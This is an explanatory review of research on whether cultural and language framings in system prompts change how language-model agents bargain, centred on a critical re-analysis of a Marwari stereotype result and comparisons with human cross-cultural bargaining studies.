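# Cultural stereotypes in prompts and the bargaining behaviour of language-model agents

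## How language models are made to bargain, and what a cultural framing is

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers can set one up as an LLM agent, which acts over several turns and can bargain by making offers, answering counter-offers, and accepting or declining a deal. Before the bargaining starts, whoever deploys the agent gives it standing instructions, called the system prompt. These have to cover the goods and the limits on the deal. They can also tie the agent to a culture by naming a community, describing a custom or specifying a language. Any such addition is called a cultural framing. The question is whether a cultural framing changes what the agent offers, concedes and accepts, and if so, why.

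Suppose a seller agent has one item, which it should not sell for less than 40, and a buyer agent can pay up to 60. In the first run, the seller's system prompt contains only the rules and limits. The second run adds the sentence "You are a Marwari trader." (The Marwaris are a merchant community with roots in Rajasthan, in north-western India, and a common Indian stereotype portrays them as shrewd with money.) The third run replaces that sentence with one that places the agent in a culture where relationships come first. Everything else stays the same, including the buyer. If the item sells for 47 in the first run, 52 in the second and 45 in the third, and the differences persist over enough repetitions to rule out chance, then changing one sentence changed the price. But we can't tell from the prices alone what about the sentence caused the change.

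### From prompt to price

*The Language of Bargaining* (2026), the experiment closest to this case, uses the set-up of NegotiationArena, an open-source platform that Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) presented in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* The models they tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and 2.1) are now outdated, but the set-up is still a good guide to how such agents work.

Each agent starts with a system prompt that contains the rules, its role, its resources and, in some games, a limit hidden from the other agent. The agents then take turns, and each must write its answer inside labelled tags: its name, resources and goal (repeated as a reminder because the models tended to invent resources), its reasoning, a message to the other agent, an acceptance or rejection, and a proposed trade in a fixed format. A small program called the parser reads the tags, removes the reasoning and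 the private lines, and passes the rest to the other agent as a user message. The game ends when one agent accepts or the turns run out. The parser records each offer as a number, separate from the messages, so changes in tone and price can be examined separately.

A private limit is only a line of text, so a weak model can ignore or misread it. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did so in about a fifth of its selling games. It treated the production cost of 40 as its target price, when the goal was to sell for as much as possible.

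### The three games and their measures

In the ultimatum game, Player 1 has 100 dollars and proposes a split. If Player 2 accepts, each receives their share; if Player 2 rejects, both get nothing. If both players care only about money and expect the same of each other, Player 1 should offer the smallest possible amount and Player 2 should accept it, since one dollar is better than none. In the decades of human experiments that Araujo and Uhlig (2026) summarise in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, proposers instead give away slightly more than 40% on average, and an even split is the most common offer.

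NegotiationArena extends the game to as many as eight turns, with counter-offers, and lets either player accept. The number of turns affects which player has the advantage. With three turns, Player 2 makes the last proposal and Player 1 can only accept or reject it, so Player 2 has the advantage if both players care only about money. Bianchi and colleagues tried both versions on GPT-4 with 10 units to split. When GPT-4 had the final decision in the classic game, it accepted practically any positive amount. The final decision in the three-turn game was the same choice between something and nothing, but GPT-4 accepted less often the lower the offer was. They suspect that GPT-4 had memorised the textbook answer to a famous game and couldn't apply it to an unfamiliar one. Results from the one-shot game are therefore an unreliable guide to how an agent will bargain over several turns.

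The Buy-Sell game is the one from the opening example. The seller's minimum is 40, the buyer's maximum is 60, the seller opens, and they have ten turns. Any price between the two limits leaves both better off than no deal, and this range, 20 wide, is the bargaining zone. Within it, a gain for one side is a loss for the other, which makes the bargaining distributive. Two measures describe the result for the seller:

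$$\text{seller advantage} = \text{price} - \text{seller's minimum}$$

$$\text{seller's share} = \frac{\text{seller advantage}}{\text{width of the bargaining zone}}$$

At a price of 47, the seller advantage is 47 − 40 = 7 and the seller's share is 7/20, or 35%. The buyer advantage is 60 − 47 = 13, or 65%. *The Language of Bargaining* reports average seller advantages of 6.9 in its English condition and 12.3 in its "Marwadi" condition, which correspond to prices of about 47 and 52. The share can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. With English prompts, GPT-3.5 as seller had average advantages between −7.5 and −12.1, depending on the opponent, so it sold the item for around 30 when it should not have accepted less than 40.

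Seller advantage also has to be read alongside the acceptance rate. A seller that gains 12 per deal but closes a deal in only half its attempts averages 6 per attempt, less than a seller that gains 7 every time.

Without any persona, the older models were poor sellers. In Bianchi and colleagues' runs, the price settled below the midpoint of 50 for most pairs, and GPT-4 as buyer paid 41 on average. The final price also rose with the seller's opening price, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Anchoring on the opening price probably doesn't explain all of this correlation, because the seller's cost varied between games and a higher cost would raise both prices. Still, the correlation suggests that a framing could raise the final price just by making the seller open higher, even if it didn't change how the seller bargained afterwards.

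In the resource exchange game, Player 1 holds 25 units of X and 5 of Y, Player 2 holds 5 of X and 25 of Y, and each should maximise its total within eight turns. Researchers measure how often the players agree, how many units change hands (the trade volume) and what each player holds at the end. *The Language of Bargaining* treats this game as integrative, meaning that trade can make both sides better off. The scoring doesn't really support this, because if every unit counts the same, the two totals always add up to 60. Trading ten X for ten Y leaves both players at their original 30, while trading ten X for three Y, which GPT-4 tended to propose in order to diversify, gives the other player a net gain of seven units. The average payoffs in the paper do add up to 60 in each of its five language conditions. A high trade volume in this game therefore doesn't indicate joint gain. For the game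 to be truly integrative, the two players would have to value X and Y differently.

### How recent models play with no framing

The effect of a framing is the change from what a model does without it, and recent models differ widely in that baseline. Araujo and Uhlig had six models play the one-shot ultimatum game with short, plain prompts and no persona, at stakes from 10 to 10,000 dollars. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% of the stake, Google's Gemma 3 offered 23%, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B offered 44%, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B offered 68%. As responders, the models stated the lowest share they would accept, which averaged from 0.2% for GPT-5 mini to 47% for Mistral 7B.

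Even these bare prompts, which mentioned no culture, weren't neutral. Half of them had the model play for itself ("You have $10") and half had it advise a person ("I need your help"). Llama 3.3 70B offered about 72 percentage points less when it was advising, with the stakes and the type of opponent held fixed.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models as proposers, using instructions from an earlier experiment in villages in north-east India. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 offered 45% on average, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 37% and Opus 4.1 20%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 4%. The villagers had offered 19%. This prompt is less neutral, because it asks the model to answer as if human and spells out that the lowest offer may earn the proposer the most. When the end of the prompt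 repeated the request to answer as if human, seven of the ten models became more generous. Five of the ten also gave more in the dictator game, where the other side can't refuse, than in the ultimatum game, where it can, although a proposer worried about rejection would do the opposite.

Language models differ widely from one another in how they bargain, but each model's own behaviour tends to vary little. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran twelve mostly small open-weight models with a plain persona. Their average ultimatum offers ranged from 20% to 60% of the pie, and only one matched the human average of 40% within the margin he had set in advance. Yet each model's average barely moved from one run to the next. Newer and larger models also show less variation than people do. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026),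 in *BehaviorBench*, compared model answers with human data on nine tasks, including personality surveys and economic games. The leading general-purpose models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro among them) reproduced only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. This matters for culture because members of any community differ in how they bargain. A model that gives every "Marwari" seller nearly the same price fails to reproduce that variation, even if it gets the average right.

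Both ultimatum studies with named prompts above used models from 2025 or earlier. The figures were 7.5% for GPT-5 mini and 45% for GPT-5.1, under different prompts, so it would be rash to guess what a newer model from the same company does.

### Script, stereotype, priming

Explanations of framing effects use three terms from psychology. One is "script", a learned expectation of how a type of situation unfolds and what each role does in it. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson developed the idea in the 1970s. Their standard example was the restaurant, where regular diners know without being told that they order first, then eat, then get the bill. Haggling in a market also has a script, in which the seller starts high, the buyer protests and their prices gradually move closer together.

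A stereotype is a generalisation about a group that someone applies to its members regardless of accuracy, variation or context. The journalist Walter Lippmann borrowed the word from printing in 1922. A stereotype can include a script for how someone will behave, as that of the hard-bargaining merchant does. It may be roughly right about the group's average, but the problem is that people apply it to anyone labelled as a member.

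In 1971 David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt showed that people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread", a memory effect called priming. Social psychologists later claimed much bigger effects, such as people walking more slowly after reading words associated with old age, but other laboratories failed to reproduce several of the best-known results.

In language models, "priming" means only that earlier text changes later output, which follows from how the models work. As Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, the model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers, and passes these through many layers of computation to produce a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A sentence about Marwari traders in the system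 prompt is therefore an input to every offer the agent writes, though it may not affect the price. The contested findings on priming in humans are not evidence for or against priming in language models.

### Naming a group, describing a custom, prescribing a tactic

A sentence added to the system prompt can be an identity label, a description of a custom, or a tactic instruction. "You are a Marwari trader" is an identity label, which names a group but gives no advice on how to bargain. "In your community, buyer and seller expect to deal with each other for years" describes a custom, and the agent still has to work out what that implies for the price. "Open high and concede slowly" is a tactic instruction, which states how to bargain with no reference to a group. The personas that Bianchi and colleagues gave GPT-4, one "cunning and sly" and one that had to fake desperation, belong with the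 tactic instructions, and they raised its win rate.

An agent that charges more after being told to use a tactic is following instructions, but one that charges more after being given only an identity label has supplied the tactic itself, which raises the question of where the tactic came from. Real prompts often make the two hard to separate. For example, "You are a Marwari trader, famous for never giving a discount" assigns an identity and comes close to telling the agent to refuse discounts. Even "Marwari trader" on its own combines a community with an occupation, and "trader" might raise the price without "Marwari".

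The prompt behind the Marwadi result, "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly", names a language but doesn't mention the community or the trade. "Marwadi" is the paper's spelling; the community and its language are usually called Marwari. The word "accordingly" leaves the agent to decide what bargaining in Marwadi involves beyond vocabulary.

A cultural framing may change the price for three main reasons. It may evoke a stereotype that the model absorbed from its training text and the agent then acts out. The model may instead have learned real regularities in how people of different cultures bargain, and reproduce them when the prompt makes them relevant. Or the change may have nothing to do with culture, because the extra words, or a language the model handles less well, would have shifted the price whatever they meant.

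## The case that naming a trading community calls up a trader stereotype

The Indian stereotype of the Marwari as a shrewd and tight-fisted trader certainly exists, and it could plausibly affect the price, but there is little evidence that it did. The best evidence is in the first version of *The Language of Bargaining*, from January 2026, where the price was about 47 in English and 52 in Marwadi. For a revised version, the researchers ran three times as many games per pairing of models but dropped Marwadi. Prices in the other Indian languages turned out close to the English ones, even in Punjabi, which had nearly matched Marwadi in the first version.

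### Who the Marwaris are

"Marwari" literally means someone from Marwar, a region around Jodhpur in Rajasthan, including farmers and barbers as well as merchants. In everyday use it usually means the merchant families who left Rajasthan for India's big cities, many of whom don't come from Marwar. Komatsu notes in *Gandhian or Babylonian?* (2013) that many of the most visible Marwaris in Calcutta had roots in Shekhawati, a different part of Rajasthan.

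The Marwaris' commercial success is well documented. According to The Caravan's *The Marwaris From Jagat Seth to the Birlas* (2014), a notice of a book by Thomas Timberg, they spread across India in the nineteenth century and controlled much of its inland trade by the First World War. In 2014 they made up a quarter of the Indians on the Forbes list of billionaires. Business Standard's *The Marwaris* describes earlier generations as traders, shopkeepers, moneylenders and bankers, some of whom financed wars. This history alone would give them a reputation for being good at business.

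The reputation for greed comes more from resentment. In Bengal, where many Marwaris settled, Scroll.in traces it to the battle of Plassey in 1757, when the Jagat Seth, banker to the rulers of Bengal, conspired with the British general Robert Clive against the ruler at the time. Komatsu studied a later example, a special issue on the Marwaris that the popular Hindi monthly *Chand* published in November 1929. Its 490 pages, with about 50 caricatures, mostly portray rich Marwari merchants as greedy, stingy and backward, and one article treats "Marwari" as another word for Shylock. The merchants' own memoirs and diaries describe plain living, charity and support for Gandhi. Komatsu argues that the north Indian elites behind the special issue needed the Marwaris as a contrast to their own image as modern nationalists.

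According to an interview study that Komatsu cites, by the early 1950s people said "Why are you acting like a Marwari?" to misers and persistent hagglers. A Time article from Nehru's years as prime minister also explains "Marwari" as a word for someone miserly or grasping, and calls the Marwaris India's shrewdest small businessmen. The hostility was still present in 2025, when a street fight in a Hyderabad market led to weeks of protests under the slogan "Marwadi Go Back" (Jahnavi, 2025).

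### The experiment

*The Language of Bargaining* used four models: GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic. Each model played the other three as both Player 1 and Player 2, making 12 ordered pairings. In the first version, every pairing played the ultimatum, Buy-Sell and resource exchange games ten times in each condition.

The English condition used the plain game prompts. The other four conditions added the instruction to "speak and bargain only in" Hindi, Punjabi, Gujarati or Marwadi and to "negotiate accordingly". The rest of the prompt stayed in English, and both agents in a game got the same addition. The prompts also included an instruction to give only a short rationale instead of writing out the reasoning, so that long reasoning wouldn't mask the influence of the language.

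The first version gives a total of 3,600 games. But twelve pairings, ten runs, three types of game and five conditions make 1,800, so the total seems to count each ordering twice. Each average therefore covers at most 120 games, and about 115 is a reasonable estimate after excluding failed games.

The Marwadi result comes from the Buy-Sell game. The table compares the seller advantages in the two versions of the paper, with the seller's share in brackets.

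| Condition | First version, 10 runs per pairing | Revised version, 30 runs per pairing |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.89 (34%) | 7.12 (36%) |
| Gujarati | 8.44 (42%) | 7.93 (40%) |
| Punjabi | 11.14 (56%) | 8.17 (41%) |
| Marwadi | 12.32 (62%) | dropped |

Hindi sellers averaged 8.22 (41%) in the revised version.

The Marwadi agents had no comparable success in the other two games. In the ultimatum game of the first version, Player 1 earned 59.27 out of 100 in Marwadi and 58.42 in English. In the resource exchange game, the Marwadi condition brought no gain.

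### How a word could raise a price

The first version explains the high Marwadi prices by the community's reputation for commerce, and cites Timberg's 1978 history of Marwari business for it. The explanation needs four things to be true:

1. The text that models learn from associates Marwaris with shrewd trading.
2. The word "Marwadi" in a prompt brings up this association, even if the prompt only uses it as the name of a language.
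3. The association includes a way of bargaining that helps the seller.
4. This way of bargaining raises the price, and labels without a trading reputation raise it less.

There is good evidence that models pick up the association from their training text. For *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023), Dev, Goyal and colleagues asked students at Indian public universities to write down stereotypes they knew, and got 655 usable answers. They also looked for such stereotypes in language models, and "Marwadi, miser" was among those the models inferred. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (2022) had already reported Indian stereotypes about regions and religions in text collections and models. These models are old, but newer ones learn from much the same kind of text, so they have very likely picked up the stereotype too.

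The best evidence that identity labels change the numbers models give, and don't just call up stereotypes, comes from models that give advice. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models about salaries, raises, counter-offers and freelance prices for Indian technology workers. It used 39,150 prompts in English and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) and 87 identities, such as a caste, a religion or a region. When two prompts gave the same qualifications, experience or service and differed only in identity, the answers differed by 20.2% on average, roughly the difference between 100 and 122. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so the problem isn't limited to older systems.

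The 20.2% is an average of absolute differences, so it would be above zero even if each label pushed the answers up or down arbitrarily. It therefore doesn't show that the models apply stereotypes consistently. Nair and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the random variation in sampling, but a model may still answer differently simply because the prompt contains different words. They therefore also measure whether the same identities consistently get high or low answers across different worker profiles. A stable order would point to an association with the group rather than sensitivity to wording.

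The identity in these prompts also belongs to a user or a customer, and the model only gives advice. If a model recommends a higher counter-offer to a user from the Baniya merchant caste, it may be predicting what an employer would pay such a person. That is different from an agent saying it can't go below 55 because it has taken on the role of a merchant. The findings of Nair and colleagues therefore support the claim that a label can change the number a model recommends, but not the claim that a trader label makes a model bargain like a trader.

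### Could the gap be chance?

In the ultimatum game the answer is clearly yes. The standard deviation, which measures how far single games typically lie from the average, was about 22 in Marwadi and 16 in English. With 115 games in each condition, the standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{22^2}{115} + \frac{16^2}{115}} \approx 2.5$$

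The Marwadi lead of 0.85 is about a third of a standard error. Researchers usually look for a difference of at least two standard errors before they treat it as more than chance.

The Buy-Sell gap looks much less likely to be due to chance. Marwadi sellers were ahead by 5.43 (12.32 − 6.89). If the standard deviation is 12, close to the English figure in the revised version, the standard error is about 1.6 and the gap is 3.4 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

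This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the 115 games as independent. Ten games between the same two models with the same prompts are nearly repeats. In the revised version, GPT-4o as an English seller averaged 59 to 60 against every opponent, so another game adds little information. Comparing each pairing with itself across languages removes fixed differences between models. But it doesn't help if a label raises some models' results and lowers others', and there are only four models.

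The Gujarati results suggest that labels push different models in different directions. One passage in the revised paper seems to mix up the roles, but it can be corrected because buyer and seller advantages always add up to 20. With the roles corrected, GPT-3.5 as a seller lost 6.5 to 8.1 per deal in English and only 0.4 to 2.0 in Gujarati, while GPT-4o's advantage fell from 19–20 to 13–17. GPT-3.5 therefore did about 6 better in Gujarati, and GPT-4o did nearly 5 worse.

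If the effect of Marwadi varied that much between models, the standard deviation across the four would be at least 4.4, and the standard error of the average effect at least 4.4/√4 = 2.2. The gap of 5.43 would then be at most 2.5 standard errors, but with only four models it would need to be about 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level. This estimate is rough because it uses the spread from another language, but it is the right kind for a claim about language models in general. The smaller standard error of 1.6 would be appropriate only for a claim about these particular pairings.

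The GPT-3.5 figures also suggest that part of the price rise could have come from GPT-3.5 no longer selling below its minimum, rather than from shrewd bargaining. In the first version, GPT-3.5 was the seller in a quarter of the pairings and sold at an average loss of 7.5 to 12.1 in English. If it had merely broken even in Marwadi, the overall average would have risen by about 2.5, nearly half of the gap. In Gujarati, GPT-3.5 did come close to breaking even.

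### What happened with more games

With 30 runs per pairing, the seller advantage barely changed in English but fell from 11.14 to 8.17 in Punjabi. Punjabi's lead over English shrank from 4.25 to 1.05, just over one standard error, and none of the six comparisons between languages was close to significant. If the 30 runs include the original ten, the twenty new ones averaged roughly 6.7 in Punjabi, slightly below English.

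Marwadi's seller advantage would probably have fallen too. It was the highest in the first version, and the highest of several noisy averages is usually inflated by chance. If Marwadi's lead had shrunk in the same proportion as Punjabi's, it would have been about 1.3, which means an average price of about 48.5 instead of 52.3. That lead would still be in the direction the stereotype predicts, but it would be too small for an experiment of this size to distinguish from zero.

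The ICLR abstract for *The Language of Bargaining* names only Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, and it isn't clear why Marwadi, which was in the first version, is missing. One possible reason is a new check on whether the agents wrote in the language they were told to use. The researchers used a tool that covers 22 Indian languages and found that between 90% and 98% of the messages complied. Marwari isn't among the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, so the tool may not cover it. This leaves open whether the agents in the first version's Marwadi games wrote in Marwari, Hindi or something in between.

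These are the revised averages for all three games:

| Measure | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum: first offer | 43.31 | 43.20 | 45.08 | 37.96 |
| Ultimatum: Player 1's payoff | 62.09 | 58.64 | 59.42 | 63.29 |
| Ultimatum: acceptance rate | 93.1% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Buy-Sell: seller advantage | 7.12 | 7.93 | 8.22 | 8.17 |
| Buy-Sell: acceptance rate | 97.1% | 98.8% | 100% | 99.4% |
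| Resource exchange: trade volume | 16.05 | 18.77 | 18.70 | 18.59 |
| Resource exchange: acceptance rate | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.5% | 92.4% |

Even these averages may not be comparable. The Buy-Sell acceptance rates cover 350 of the 360 planned games in English, but only 308 in Punjabi. If the missing games broke down because a model struggled with the language, the remaining Punjabi games overrepresent those in which the models coped better with it.

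The revised version also reports a result as strong as the Marwadi one that did not hold under other wordings of the prompt. To check whether the exact prompt mattered, the researchers repeated the ultimatum game with two paraphrases of the language instruction, and then with the instruction written in the language itself. Under one paraphrase, with 120 games per condition, Player 1 earned 74.7 in Punjabi and 63.5 in English. That lead of 11.2 is 3.8 standard errors, more than the Marwadi gap in the Buy-Sell game. The lead was only 5.0 under the other paraphrase, 1.2 with the original wording, and 0.3 with the instruction in Punjabi. Either the large lead was partly luck or it depended on one phrasing. The same could be true of the Marwadi gap, which was measured with a single wording.

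### Punjabi prices and Gujarati merchants

Even if the first version's averages are right, they don't fit a trading stereotype very well. Gujaratis have a reputation for business that is at least as easy to document as the Marwaris'. In the survey by Dev and colleagues, 24 respondents, all at universities in western India, wrote that Gujaratis are business people. An old saying holds that Marwaris get to places bullock carts can't reach, and Sudhir, in *‘Marwari Go Back’ campaign gains momentum in Telangana*, explains it as praise for traders from both Rajasthan and Gujarat. Yet the Gujarati sellers were only about one standard error ahead of the English ones.

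Punjabi sellers came within 1.18 of Marwadi sellers, a difference of less than one standard error. Punjab has trading castes of its own, but Punjabis are popularly associated more with farming and the army than with trade.

The stereotype explanation could reasonably account for why "Gujarati" had so little effect. More than 50 million people speak Gujarati, and much has been written in it and about it, so for a language model the word may mostly refer to the language. "Marwadi" is rarer, and a larger proportion of its uses may be about business families. This argument doesn't explain why "Punjabi" had such a large effect.

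The most persistent result in the revised version is that Punjabi agents had the lowest average first offer in the ultimatum game under all four wordings, although the difference from English was significant under only two. With the original wording they offered 38, against 43 in English. Punjabis have more of a reputation for generosity than for stinginess. So if a stereotype caused the Marwadi prices, something else probably caused the low Punjabi offers, and it could have affected the Marwadi prices as well.

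### Why would only the seller gain?

In the Marwadi games, the buyer and the seller had the same language instruction. The stereotype is at least as much about buying at a low price as about selling at a high one, since the hagglers in the interview study that Komatsu cites bargained prices down. If both agents bargained harder, negotiations would probably take longer and perhaps produce fewer deals, with no obvious change in the average price.

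The prediction could still be right for either of two reasons. The stereotype may fit only the seller's role. A Marwari with goods to sell is a merchant, which is an easy role to play, but wanting to buy something doesn't make someone a merchant. This would also explain the lack of a Marwadi gain in the ultimatum game, since splitting 100 dollars isn't trade. Alternatively, the seller may benefit from naming the first price. In the runs by Bianchi and colleagues, a higher opening price went with a higher final price, so if both agents became more ambitious, the seller might come out ahead.

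Both ideas are plausible, and the one about roles seems better. But they limit the stereotype's effect to the one role and the one game in which it appeared. The experiment also can't test either idea, because it never gave the language instruction to only one agent. If the idea about roles is right, a Marwadi seller should do better than an English seller against an English buyer, but a Marwadi buyer should do no better than an English buyer against an English seller.

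### Larger trades and "relational exchange"

The first version gave a cultural explanation for the resource exchange game too. Agents traded more units in the Indian languages, which the researchers interpreted as relational exchange, meaning trade that serves a lasting relationship as well as the immediate deal.

After the revision, agents still exchanged more units in the three Indian languages (about 18.7 in each) than in English (16), and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But this is weak evidence of relational exchange, because a high volume in this game doesn't mean joint gain, and each player ended up with about 30 units either way. The three languages also differ by no more than 0.2 units, so the increase isn't specific to any one community. It might come from something the Indian cultures share, or from having any language instruction.

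The first version also found lower acceptance in Hindi, which is hard to reconcile with agents following relational norms. If those norms also include rejecting disrespectful offers, then agreement and refusal fit them equally well, and neither is evidence for them. The same problem arises when both hard bargaining and generous trading count as evidence of culture.

The revised version doesn't solve this problem. Its two hypotheses are that language systematically changes strategy and that the effects differ between types of game, and neither specifies the direction of the effects. The researchers count lower acceptance in the ultimatum game as support for the first hypothesis, larger trades in the resource exchange game as partial support for it, and the contrast between the two games as support for the second. Higher acceptance and smaller trades would have supported the hypotheses just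 as well.

The drop in acceptance is also smaller than it looks. A failed ultimatum game pays both players nothing, so if only 70% of games ended in a deal, average payoffs couldn't add up to more than 70. Under one paraphrase, the Punjabi acceptance rate was 70%, but the payoffs add up to almost 97. The rate apparently leaves out deals in which Player 1 accepted a counter-offer. Judging by the payoffs in the main runs, about 98% of games ended in a deal in English, 97% in Punjabi, 96% in Hindi and 94% in Gujarati. On this reading, Indian-language agents made more counter-offers but nearly always agreed in the end.

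### The paper's own limits, and newer models

*The Language of Bargaining* lists several limitations. Its games involve no long-term relationships and pit models only against other models. The English system prompts may weaken the effect of the language, and some models gave their rationale in English instead of the required language. The researchers also warn against drawing conclusions about real communities. They think the differences reflect patterns in the training text, and that any resemblance to a stereotype is a by-product of how models learn.

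The warning about real communities is right, since a model's behaviour in these games isn't evidence of how Marwaris bargain. But the statement about training text is the stereotype explanation, which the experiment didn't test. Confirming it would require evidence of what the word "Marwadi" changes inside the model, or at least comparisons with a trader label that mentions no language and with an invented community that has no stereotype.

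All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the weakest of them had a large influence on the averages. A current model is unlikely to sell an item for 30 when its minimum is 40, so one possible source of the Marwadi gap has probably disappeared. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, ran the same three games with models that were at the frontier in late 2025 to see how better general reasoning changes their bargaining, but they compared models and did not study cultural labels. Nair and colleagues tested bare community labels on models from 2026, including in requests for a counter-offer, and the labels changed the numbers the models gave. A small change to their method, giving the label to an agent that has something to sell and letting it bargain, would test the stereotype explanation directly.

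## The case that models reproduce real cultural differences

Models learn the stereotype of the tight-fisted Marwari from training text that also includes trade histories, ethnographies, business textbooks and travellers' advice on haggling. A cultural framing could therefore draw on real knowledge as well as the stereotype. On the most favourable reading, a "Marwari trader" agent asks for more because real Marwari traders in the same position would.

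That would be cultural sensitivity: behaviour that fits how people of a culture act in the given setting, varies as they do, and adjusts to information about the individual. To check for it, researchers need data on how those people bargain. There don't seem to be any for Marwaris, but there are plenty for other groups. People from different cultures do bargain differently, though the differences are often small and some contradict popular stereotypes. When models answer surveys, they reproduce some real cultural differences, though usually smaller than those found among people. The evidence that they do so when they bargain is poor.

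### How much bargaining varies between cultures

In the late 1990s, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The average offer ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) summarises the results, reporting more variation than earlier cross-cultural research had found and no society whose members behaved purely selfishly. People cooperated more in societies that had closer ties to markets and where cooperation brought greater benefits in daily life. This is some evidence against the idea that a trading background should make an agent stingier, although villagers who sell some of their crops are very different from a merchant caste.

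*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined results from many countries. The working-paper version covered 75 results from 37 papers, with an average offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16%. Responders' behaviour differed between world regions, but proposers' behaviour did not. With one exception, the traits behind the best-known cultural classifications of countries couldn't explain the differences.

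If a cultural framing calls up this kind of knowledge, it should change what an agent accepts more than what it offers. But the most persistent result in *The Language of Bargaining*, the low first offer in Punjabi, is a change in what the agent offers.

A community's average offer is also a poor predictor of what any one member will offer. In ultimatum experiments, the standard deviation of offers within one country can easily be 18 percentage points. Suppose two communities both have that spread, and their average offers differ by 10 points. A random member of the more generous community would then offer more than a random member of the other only about 65% of the time.

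### Individualism scores, and an attempt to prime them

The habit of calling whole countries individualist or collectivist owes a lot to Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who analysed surveys of IBM employees from around 1970. On his individualism scale, which runs from about 0 to 100, the United States scores 91, India 48 and China 20.

These scores come from the staff of one company, and a national average doesn't determine how any one person behaves. India's single score of 48 covers more than a billion people and isn't clearly collectivist, and Marwaris have no score of their own. It is also doubtful that individualism and collectivism are opposite ends of one scale. In 2002, Daphna Oyserman, Heather Coon and Markus Kemmelmeier combined studies that measured the two separately and found that Americans were no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans.

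The scores may still have some predictive value. Marini and Ulivieri (2024), in *Meta-analyses in Economic Psychology*, found that a country's individualism predicts results in dictator games, tax evasion games and choices between risky options, after they controlled for economic development and cultural heterogeneity. None of these tasks involves bargaining, because there is no other party who can refuse.

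Comparing countries can't isolate the effect of individualism, because countries differ in many other ways. Jiao and Zhao (2023), in *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, therefore tried to change individualism directly in an experiment with 236 young adults in China. One group did a task meant to bring collectivist values to mind, another did an individualist version, and a control group did neither. Everyone then played ten rounds of the ultimatum and dictator games.

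| | Collectivist priming | Individualist priming | No priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ultimatum offer | 37.3% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Average dictator gift | 16.5% | 14.7% | 16.6% |
| Ultimatum offers accepted | 78.8% | 72.9% | 77.9% |

The priming made no difference to ultimatum offers. The two primed groups differed by 0.06 points, with standard deviations of 16 and 20 points. Acceptance differed by 5.9 points, but nearly all of that came from the individualist group accepting less. Collectivist priming raised acceptance by only one point compared with no priming.

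Even the acceptance gap is uncertain. The main significance test (p = 0.011) seems to treat each participant's ten decisions as independent, which understates the uncertainty. The estimates for offers of 20% or less are also unstable. One regression puts the gap between the two primed groups at 2.88 on its statistical scale, and another, which adds the control group, implies about 0.17. Given the record of social priming studies, this experiment is weak evidence that collectivist values make people more willing to accept offers, and no evidence that they make people offer more.

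### Collectivist cultures and hard bargaining

Researchers who study whole negotiations rather than single offers find that cultures differ in more than how tough their negotiators are. Jeanne Brett, Wendi Adair and their colleagues have compared American and Japanese negotiators for decades. Americans tend to ask directly what the other side wants and to answer such questions, while Japanese negotiators rely more on exchanging offers and inferring priorities from them. In a 2007 study of 20 American and 20 Japanese pairs, Adair, Laurie Weingart and Brett found that early first offers were associated with higher joint gains among the Japanese, for whom the offers conveyed information, and lower joint gains among the Americans, for whom they acted as anchors.

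An agent with real knowledge of these cultures would therefore change how it uses offers, and the change would show up mainly in bargaining over several issues, not in the Buy-Sell game.

A 2016 study by Soroush Aslani, Brett, Adair and others compared negotiators in the United States, China and Qatar who were setting up a new business relationship. The Chinese and Qatari negotiators used more competitive strategies than the Americans. The Chinese result goes against the common image of East Asian cultures as harmonious and cooperative. A likely reason is that norms of harmony apply most strongly between people who already have a relationship, and a new business partner is still a stranger.

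If a prompt describes an agent's culture as collectivist and the agent becomes more generous to a stranger, the change is weak evidence of cultural knowledge and may be closer to a stereotype. An agent that drew on this research would treat an old partner differently from an unknown buyer.

### Traders who were collectivists

Comparing a "Marwari trader" with an agent from a "collectivist culture" can also obscure the possibility that traders may be collectivist themselves, as the best-known historical case suggests. From the late 1980s, the economist Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily have cheated them. In Greif's account, the merchants hired one another as agents, passed on news of any cheating,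 and collectively refused to deal with a cheat until he had paid compensation. An agent would lose more if the whole group excluded him than he could gain by stealing from one merchant. Greif called this a collectivist system and contrasted it with the more individualist one in Genoa, where merchants came to rely on formal contracts and courts.

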